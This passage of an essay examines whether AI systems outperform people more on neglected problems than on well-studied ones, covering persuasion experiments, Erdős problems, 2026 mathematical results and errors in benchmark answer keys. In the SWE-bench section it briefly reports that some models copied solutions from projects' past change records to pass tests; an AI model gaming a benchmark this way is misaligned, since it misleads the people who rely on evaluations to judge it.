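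Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that better measurement eventually stops improving predictions. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can quickly amplify it to a visible scale. A forecaster may still be able to predict averages, such as typical weather from climate records, but in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically too. Nobody knows whether the whole brain does, but if it does, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a person would respond to an argument.

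Chaos lowers the best possible score, which limits the AI's lead on both studied and unstudied problems. The lead could still be larger on the unstudied ones. Weather forecasters needed decades of work to get as close to the limit as they are now. If nobody had studied a chaotic system, people would probably start much further below its limit, and a more capable AI might reach it sooner.

Several readers replied on LessWrong that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it in parts of the machine where the next shot is easy to control. One reader added that chaotic systems are easy to steer because small pushes have large effects. In the example above, adding 0.0001 to the number changes it by about 0.41 twelve steps later. But using that sensitivity requires knowing the system's current state precisely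 and continuing to correct its course. Other readers pointed out that a system left alone will soon drift off course, and that steering is much harder when other agents push back.

Chaos is therefore less of an obstacle for an AI that can steer the system than for one that can only answer questions. Steering also requires knowing where the system is stable. On an unstudied problem, nobody has mapped the stable regions, so an AI would have to find them by trial and error.

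### How much room people leave

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will greatly outperform people on relatively few real tasks. Machines win at chess largely because people are slow, but most work does not depend on fast reactions or long calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor count these tools as part of human ability, and they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people using AI. If people can use AI in the comparison, almost any lead disappears by definition, whether or not anyone has studied the problem.

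Their more testable claim is that people are already close to the irreducible error in some important areas, which is the error that remains however capable the predictor is. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. People have practiced both skills a great deal, so even if they are near the limit there, they may be far from it on problems that nobody has worked on. The persuasion results are still useful because they test whether long practice brings people close to the limit.

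*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the human experts could win prizes of up to £1,000.

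| Human persuaders | Practice or preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's margin over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
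| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table slightly understates how much the gap closed, because the coached debaters' margin uses the AI's results from their own experiment. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points. But the improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The most persuasive human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments.

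In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also made the AI write at roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2). The number of checkable claims in each conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims.

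This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is an important human limitation, but not their view that speed rarely matters. The AI also moved opinions further than the elite debaters did, so the debaters were not close to the limit of persuasion in this setting. The results do not show that the AI's lead would be larger on an unstudied issue. People had already argued about these policies at length, which gave the AI many facts to use. If nobody had researched an issue, an AI that stuck to the truth would have much less to say. The AI's advantage was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), but this is only weak evidence that its lead would grow on unstudied issues, because it reflects what the listeners knew rather than what anyone had found out.

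In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

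Most of the effect on opinions did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. That left the AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

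None of this directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and a donation of up to £1 is small. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. The experiments also used text conversations between strangers, and participants could not paste in prepared answers, which may have slowed the human persuaders. A face-to-face conversation with a trusted friend or doctor could turn out differently.

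### Waiting for experiments and data

Thinking faster or better does not help when the missing ingredient is data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers this problem in his essay on the benefits of powerful AI (Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*). He asks how much an increase in intelligence helps if everything else stays the same, much as an economist might ask how much an air force gains from more pilots when it has run out of planes. He lists five factors that can hold intelligence back:

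- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from particle accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do, for example in clinical trials.
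- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The first two factors are a particular problem for the attention claim, because earlier researchers have usually done at least some of the experiments on a well-studied problem. Suppose a medical project takes people two years of thought and eight years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in about a week, but the project would still take just over eight years, compared with ten for people. If the experimental results had already been published, people would need two years and the AI about a week. The AI is about 100 times as fast as people on the studied problem but only 1.25 times as fast on the unstudied one. It saves about two years in both cases, so the result again depends on whether the lead is measured as a ratio or as time saved.

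Amodei answers that, besides analysing existing data, a powerful AI could choose which experiments to run, direct people or robots in the laboratory, and invent new methods of measurement. It might also find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals. He therefore expects AI to face severe bottlenecks at first and to work around more of them over time, except those set by physical laws. In the example above, an AI that needed half as many experiments would finish in about four years.

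He thinks much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Another is that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. These examples may be misleading, because a good idea looks more obvious once it has worked, and successful scientists attract more money and better colleagues.

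Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful when experiments involve people. Testing drugs or economic policies can harm people, and they think societies probably will not and should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed, but each result would still take time.

CRISPR also shows that an unstudied question does not always require new data. Researchers had already discovered the bacterial system it came from before anyone worked on using it as a gene editor. An AI that noticed such connections could gain a large lead before running any experiments. It could also gain a large lead on unstudied problems in mathematics or games, where it can generate its own evidence by calculation. Its advantage would be much smaller on a newly discovered disease, because both the AI and human researchers would have to wait for the first patients'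 results.

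## Have AI systems gained more on neglected problems than on well-studied ones?

The record so far does not show that AI has gained most on neglected problems. Some of its clearest leads over humans are in chess and Go, which people had studied for centuries, and in 2026 it helped settle several of the most famous open questions in mathematics. AI has also solved many neglected problems, but most of these seem to have been easy. The claim could still be true, because almost none of this evidence compares problems of equal difficulty, and developers report far more successes than failures.

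### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. Deep Blue scored 58% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, which corresponds to a lead of about 120.

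As Manheim notes, chess programs did not become far better than the best grandmasters until around a decade after Deep Blue. Stockfish is now rated roughly 3,600 on the usual computer rating lists, while Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882. The two scales may not match, because people and programs seldom play each other in rated games. If they did match, a gap of 700 points would mean the program scores about 98% of the available points.

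Go took much less time. AlphaGo first beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Around New Year 2017, a later version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

These results are evidence against the simple form of the conjecture, in which AI pulls ahead mainly where people have done little work, because the machines pulled far ahead despite centuries of human study. People kept studying chess after 1997, with strong programs to learn from, but the lead still grew because the programs improved faster. These results do not test the attention claim, however, which would need a comparison with games that nobody had played. Developers also had a reason to choose chess and Go, since beating strong players is a more meaningful achievement.

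### Erdős problems that few people had tried

Mathematics allows a better comparison because its open problems range from obscure to famous. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 565 solved problems on the site and 652 open ones.

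An "open" label on the Erdős Problems site mainly means that nobody has found a published answer. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), two mathematicians describe using the model to find published solutions to 10 problems the site did not list as solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an open Erdős problem found entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in 1977.

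Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give an unusually full account of failures as well as successes. In one week of December 2025, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia tried all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent judged 212 of its own answers to be potentially correct, and mathematicians were able to mark 200 of them:

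- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
- 8 were correct, but the answer was already in the literature.
- 5 were correct and apparently new, which is 0.7% of the 700 problems.

Nine solutions appeared new before the team finished searching the literature, and five remained afterwards. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

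Other large-scale attempts had similar success rates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in which 1% to 2% succeeded. In May 2026 a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%. That rate may be too high, because Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results concern seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously resolved.

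Bloom says that many of the problems AI has solved had been forgotten by mathematicians until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems. The table orders some examples roughly by how much earlier work people had done on them. Its details come from Adamczewski and Bloom, Feng and colleagues, Quanta Magazine and Nature.

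| Erdős problem | Earlier human work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| #1089 | A 1981 paper answers it in passing | Aletheia found its own solution |
| #397 | Nearly identical to a 2012 training problem for China's olympiad team | Aletheia, and later GPT-5.2 Pro with another AI tool, found the same simple counterexample |
| #652 | Published results imply the answer at once | Aletheia made the connection |
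| #728 | Similar results by similar methods, but no known solution | GPT-5.2 Pro found a solution |
| #1051 | Papers on closely related problems | Aletheia found the first known solution |
| #1196 | Several people had tried, and they began in the same way | A GPT model solved it by a different route |
| #90, #146 and #183 | Numerous papers and partial results | AI solved all three |

The mathematician Terence Tao started a wiki that tracks AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the problems there that AI solved without significant human help. For 57 of them, nobody has identified comparable literature. For another 24, somebody found comparable literature afterwards, and for 37 it was known from the start. So about half of these solutions had comparable literature, and the share could rise as people search further.

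In January 2026 Tao described a trade-off between how much AI contributed and how difficult or novel the solution was. Fully autonomous solutions were mostly short and followed a standard technique, while people did most of the work in the difficult papers. According to The Decoder, he attributes this partly to a selection effect. Running an AI on hundreds of problems is easy, so AI suits the many obscure problems, which often have straightforward solutions. He estimated that only 1% to 2% of the open problems were that simple.

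These solutions probably don't show a lead over the best humans, who had never seriously attempted most of these problems. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any problem that Aletheia solved. If so, Aletheia had almost no lead over that expert. Its advantage was that it could try 700 problems in a week, which no group of experts was likely to do. This may matter a great deal in practice, because experts have no time for neglected problems. But the advantage is in how much work Aletheia can do, while the attention claim is about how well the AI does when people try too.

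### Famous problems

Human ability is much easier to judge on a famous problem, because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. An AI that solves such a problem has done something the best humans had not managed in decades. In 2026, AI systems contributed to several such results. Some come with proofs in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, so a computer can check every step.

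| Problem | Age | Result with AI in 2026 | Verification by the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (Erdős #90) | 80 years | An OpenAI model found a counterexample (May) | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 years | Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample (July) | Several mathematicians and a formal proof in Isabelle confirm it |
| Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | 79 years | Claude produced a 108-page construction (August) | A Lean version exists, and experts find it plausible but are still examining it |
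| Problems in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Varies | An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the proofs (October) | About half had no full verification at release, and OpenAI withdrew three |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Claude helped produce a proof in Lean (November) | Several independent checking programs accept it, but no human fully understands it |

A polynomial map sends each point to another point using polynomial formulas, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map of three-dimensional space that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

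A counterexample like this is easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it in Isabelle almost at once (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and there is no serious doubt about the result. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still unsolved (Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

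OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are much harder to assess. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the manuscripts on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some well-known questions among their topics, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI soon revised another fourteen.

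Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof in Lean. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker from Liu's own line of research, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts, though mathematicians can often repair such mistakes. In November Liu still described the results as important "if correct".

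If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried. That figure doesn't show whether prior attention mattered, because it combines famous questions with obscure ones. Rating all 4,000 problems by how much work people had done on them, and recording which ones the model failed to solve, would provide some of the best available evidence on whether AI gains more on neglected problems.

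The Riemann hypothesis is probably the most studied problem that AI has helped to solve. If all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, as the hypothesis states, that would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct. Within a week, a team at Anthropic had published a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed checks by two outside mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

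As of early December, mathematicians are still working through the Riemann proof. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields Medal winner James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a heavily AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Liu's November notes, nobody had independently checked that solution.

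### What the AI inherited from earlier work

These results count against the idea that AI can add little to heavily studied problems, but they also show how much AI can gain from earlier study. An outline of the Riemann proof in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* connects the prime numbers with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, all of which mathematicians had developed long before. Alpöge also chose the general approach before Claude took over much of the technical work. Claude would have had far less to build on in a problem with no such background.

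But inherited knowledge can also mislead people. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture and spent decades trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture, but both were false. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. On Erdős problem #1196, everyone who had tried reportedly began by restating the question in terms of probability, whereas the GPT model solved it in its original terms.

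The toy model leaves out this possibility, since more inherited knowledge always raises the score. A more realistic model would separate attention to a problem from attention to each way of solving it. People had studied the unit distance problem heavily but had given very little attention to the approach that worked. This suggests a narrower version of the attention claim, that AI gains most by trying approaches people have neglected, even on famous problems. Three cases cannot establish it, especially since people chose them because the AI had succeeded.

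A problem's reputation for difficulty can hold back AI as well as people. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got better results with prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. A model may therefore do worse on a famous problem simply because it recognises it, which would make the AI's lead look smaller on the problems people have studied most.

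### Enzymes and unpublished research

Experimental science has produced fewer clear cases. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

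If Claude found the system with little help, the discovery is an example of AI succeeding where people had done little work. But if the Copenhagen group's account is right, people had already spent years on the system, and the AI had some of their results. Someone who judged prior attention by searching the published literature could easily miss their work.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

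These questions were new to the AI, but the authors had already worked on them. In the toy model, that earlier work would count as inherited knowledge that the AI lacked, so the AI could fall behind even if it was the more capable researcher. The authors may also have preferred their own approach. The comparison would be fairer if the judges also saw work by other human researchers who had started from the same questions with the same amount of time. Still, the result does not support the idea that today's AI does best where there is nothing to copy.

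### How to measure prior attention

Researchers need a measure of prior attention to compare its effect across many problems. The year someone first posed a problem is easy to find. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected records of open problems that mathematicians had worked on with AI. Of the 329 dated records, 92 concerned problems from before 2000 and 36 concerned those from 2026, but another 388 records had no date. Age is also a poor guide to effort, because mathematicians may ignore an old problem for decades, while a new one can attract dozens of people within a week.

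Counting papers is better, but it misses failed attempts, which people seldom publish. It can also miss relevant work that uses different words, such as the 1981 paper that answered Erdős problem #1089 without mentioning it. Hours of work would fit the claim better, but hardly anyone records them.

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans instead measured how close a possible discovery is to the scientists who might make it. Their method represents the literature as a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it discusses. A program then takes random walks through the network. For example, a walk might start at the property of turning heat into electricity, move to a researcher who has written about it, and then to a material the same researcher has studied for another purpose. If many walks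 connect the property with the material, some scientist is well placed to think of connecting them.

Adding information about scientists improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over methods that used only the content of papers. The gain was especially large where the literature was sparse. The information helped because the program was predicting what people would do next, which is different from doing better than they would.

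Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for "alien" hypotheses, which seem scientifically promising but are far from what scientists are working on. They estimated that people would be unlikely to pursue these ideas until the distant future without a deliberate push. The method gives researchers a graded measure of neglect that they can calculate before anyone knows whether an idea works.

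But a hypothesis that looks promising may still be false, and the measure covers only ideas that the program can assemble from materials, properties and people already in the literature. To test the attention claim, researchers would have to choose hypotheses at different distances and compare how well AI systems and human experts investigate them. Sourati and Evans did not run this comparison because they were studying how to generate ideas.

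### Easy problems and missing failures

Even a perfect measure of attention would leave two confounds. The first is that neglected problems may be easier. People solve the easy problems they try, so the ones that stay open after many attempts tend to be hard.

A small example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of all new problems are easy, and that each expert who tries an easy problem has a 50% chance of solving it. Nobody can solve the hard ones. An easy problem has only a one in 32 chance of remaining unsolved after five independent attempts, so only one in 33 of the problems still open at that point is easy. An AI exactly as good as one expert would solve 25% of the untried problems and about 1.5% of those still open after five attempts. It would seem to do far better on neglected problems, although it is no better than an expert on any of them.

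The Erdős results look much like this. To remove the effect, researchers would need to match the problems by difficulty, but people usually judge how hard an open problem is by how many attempts have failed, so difficulty is almost impossible to separate from prior attention. It would help to give both the neglected and the well-studied problems to human experts who have never seen them, if the experts had time and resources comparable to the AI's.

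The second confound is that people report successes more often than failures. Tao points out that someone who tries an AI on an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to say so, and that negative results spread less widely even when shared. Suppose an AI solves 20 of 1,000 obscure problems and 2 of 20 famous ones. Anyone who hears only about the solutions will think the AI is ten times as successful on obscure problems, but its success rate is 2% on those and 10% on the famous ones. The bias can also work the other way, because a solution to a famous problem makes headlines while a solution to an obscure one may go unnoticed.

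The amount of effort differs too. The DeepMind agent that tried 353 Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars per problem, whereas OpenAI used a large swarm of agents for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. AI may therefore solve famous problems partly because companies spend more on them.

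Testing AI systems on a fixed list of problems, with an equal budget for each, and publishing every failure would remove much of the reporting bias. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark does this for 68 Erdős problems, and the best model solved 3% of them. But Bloom chose problems that seemed difficult and interesting, and most had already received a lot of attention, so the benchmark has no comparable group of neglected problems.

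## Why are unstudied problems hard to turn into a benchmark?

To make an ordinary benchmark, people write questions, work out the answers, check them, record how well humans do, and give the same test to one AI system after another. Each step relies on human work that nobody has yet done on an unstudied problem, and doing that work means studying the problem.

### Finding the questions

To compare AI with people on unstudied problems, a researcher would ideally draw a random sample of them, but no list of such problems exists. People can only write down questions they have thought of, which tend to be close to what they already know. Stating a question precisely can also be a large part of the research, so a question ready for a test has already had some attention.

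Test designers also prefer questions that are easy to mark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presents several hundred new mathematics problems, each with an answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number or a matrix. This leaves out problems whose solution is a proof, an explanation or a design. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, similarly criticizes companies that build only the AI products whose results they can measure. She compares them to someone looking for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is better there.

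Choosing questions by who failed them causes a different bias. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of a test called Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had all got wrong, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any later model. In the paper's example, two models each solve half of all questions, but they score 100% and 0% on a test made up of questions that the first solves and the second fails. Open problems have the same bias against people, whose score on them is zero by definition. An AI that solves a few of them will seem ahead even if a fresh group of experts would have solved just as many.

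### When people write the answer key

FrontierMath's problems were new when their authors wrote them, but each author had to know the answer. Most of the problems are therefore like a freshly generated logic puzzle, which nobody has seen before but which belongs to a type somebody knows how to solve. If nobody had studied that type of problem, the authors would have to find the answers without established methods and would probably make more mistakes.

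Manheim's point about grandmasters grading chess programs also applies to answers written by people, which stop being a good measure once a system is better than the people who wrote them. Even a grandmaster who played against a stronger program might not be able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better. Matches between chess programs can show how large the difference is, but medical systems can't be compared that way.

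Suppose an AI correctly detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. The answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the testers count the detection as a false alarm. The cancer may be visible a year later, but Manheim doubts that anyone will check. Treatments are even harder to judge. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

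In an invented example of how this affects scores, a panel of doctors labels 100 scans as cancerous or healthy and gets 10 wrong. Another doctor and an AI then read the same scans. The doctor had the same training as the panel, so she repeats its mistakes on 9 of those 10 scans.

| | Correct where the key is right (90 scans) | Correct where the key is wrong (10 scans) | True accuracy | Score against the key |
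|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 85 | 1 | 86% | 94% |
| AI | 88 | 10 | 98% | 88% |

The AI makes 2 mistakes and the doctor makes 14, but the doctor scores 6 points higher because answers are marked against the panel's. The AI loses a mark whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, while the doctor gains marks for making the same mistakes as the panel. Even a perfect system would score only 90%, because the panel is wrong on the other 10% of scans.

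Under some conditions, researchers can correct for this without knowing the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, 2021) prove that a system's score against a human answer key cannot exceed its true accuracy if, wherever the key is wrong, the system is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. The AI in the example meets this condition, but the doctor does not.

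They also derive a limit on human accuracy from how often people agree. Whenever two people are both right, they agree. If one person being right doesn't make the others less likely to be right, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average rate of agreement. For example, if members of a large group agree with one another 80% of the time, their average accuracy is at most √0.8, or about 89%. A system that matches the group's majority answer 92% of the time must then be more accurate than the average member, provided the sample is large enough. With this method, Xu and colleagues found that several models were very probably better than the average human at judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another.

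The method is less useful for unstudied problems. It compares the system with the average person, but a lead means doing better than the best person. A model trained on human labels may also have learned to repeat people's mistakes, which would violate the first condition. And if people can do little better than guess, agreeing with them is not evidence of ability.

Errors in the answer key can also bias a test against the attention claim. If keys contain more mistakes on less studied problems, a very capable AI loses more marks there for correct answers, while people who make the same mistakes as the key lose fewer. The AI's lead could then appear to shrink on less studied problems even if it was growing.

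### How many errors the keys contain

Recent audits have found far more errors in difficult benchmarks than their makers expected.

| Benchmark | Checks before the audit | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (350 problems) | Peer review, with an estimated error rate of 1 in 20 | Errors in 42% of problems |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Three software engineers reviewed each task | Serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that a model often failed |
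| SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks) | Its makers designed it to improve on SWE-bench Verified | Serious flaws in about 30% of tasks |

Besiroglu and colleagues based the first estimate for FrontierMath on second reviews of a random sample of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI announced on 12 June in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the other 300, which may mean that the hardest problems were also the hardest to repair.

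According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking roughly the same. So a faulty answer key may still be good enough to rank AI models, which all lose marks on the same bad questions. It is much less reliable for comparing AI with people, who may make the same mistakes found in the key.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a correct answer was marked wrong. An olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The answer key listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs for which *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1). That includes (9, 2), because 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. There are infinitely many solutions,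 since any solution (*m*, *n*) with *m* at least as large as *n* leads to a larger one, (5*m* − *n*, *m*). The AI model that graded the answer marked it wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key.

Grading can introduce errors even when the answer key is right. Ballon and colleagues compared two AI graders, GPT-5 mini and the older Omni-Judge, and asked mathematicians to examine 100 answers on which the graders disagreed. Fourteen of the disagreements came from faulty questions or answer keys. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. The two graders' scores differed most on the hardest problems.

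SWE-bench asks an AI to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, then checks its code with hidden tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found 59.4% of them faulty. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so it rejected working code that used any other name. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 16% of all 500 tasks are faulty.

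OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while engineers found 249. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but some of the flaws helped the models, because lax tests let incomplete work pass. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, models must have passed some of them, because the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

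Easier tests have the same problem once models do well on them. For most of the benchmarks it examined, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes more than half of models' apparent errors to wrong labels or bad questions. In all these cases, experts could eventually work out the right answer. On an unstudied problem, they might be unable to tell whether the AI or the answer key was wrong.

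### Collecting human scores

Human performance is hard to measure even with a correct answer key. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams, made up of about 40 mathematicians and outstanding students, had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. But the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved, so the AI was ahead of the average team and behind all the teams combined.

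The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. The combined score favors people, since it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the AI only one. Epoch AI also tried to estimate a human score for the full benchmark by adjusting for difficulty, and got between 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19%, so Epoch AI put little trust in it.

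An unstudied problem has no experts, so researchers would have to guess which neighbouring fields were relevant, recruit people from them, and decide how long to let the recruits work. Epoch AI thinks the teams might have done much better with more time. But more time also means more study, so it would help to record the recruits' best result after an hour, a day and a month to see how much of the AI's lead disappears as they learn.

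### Too few successes to count

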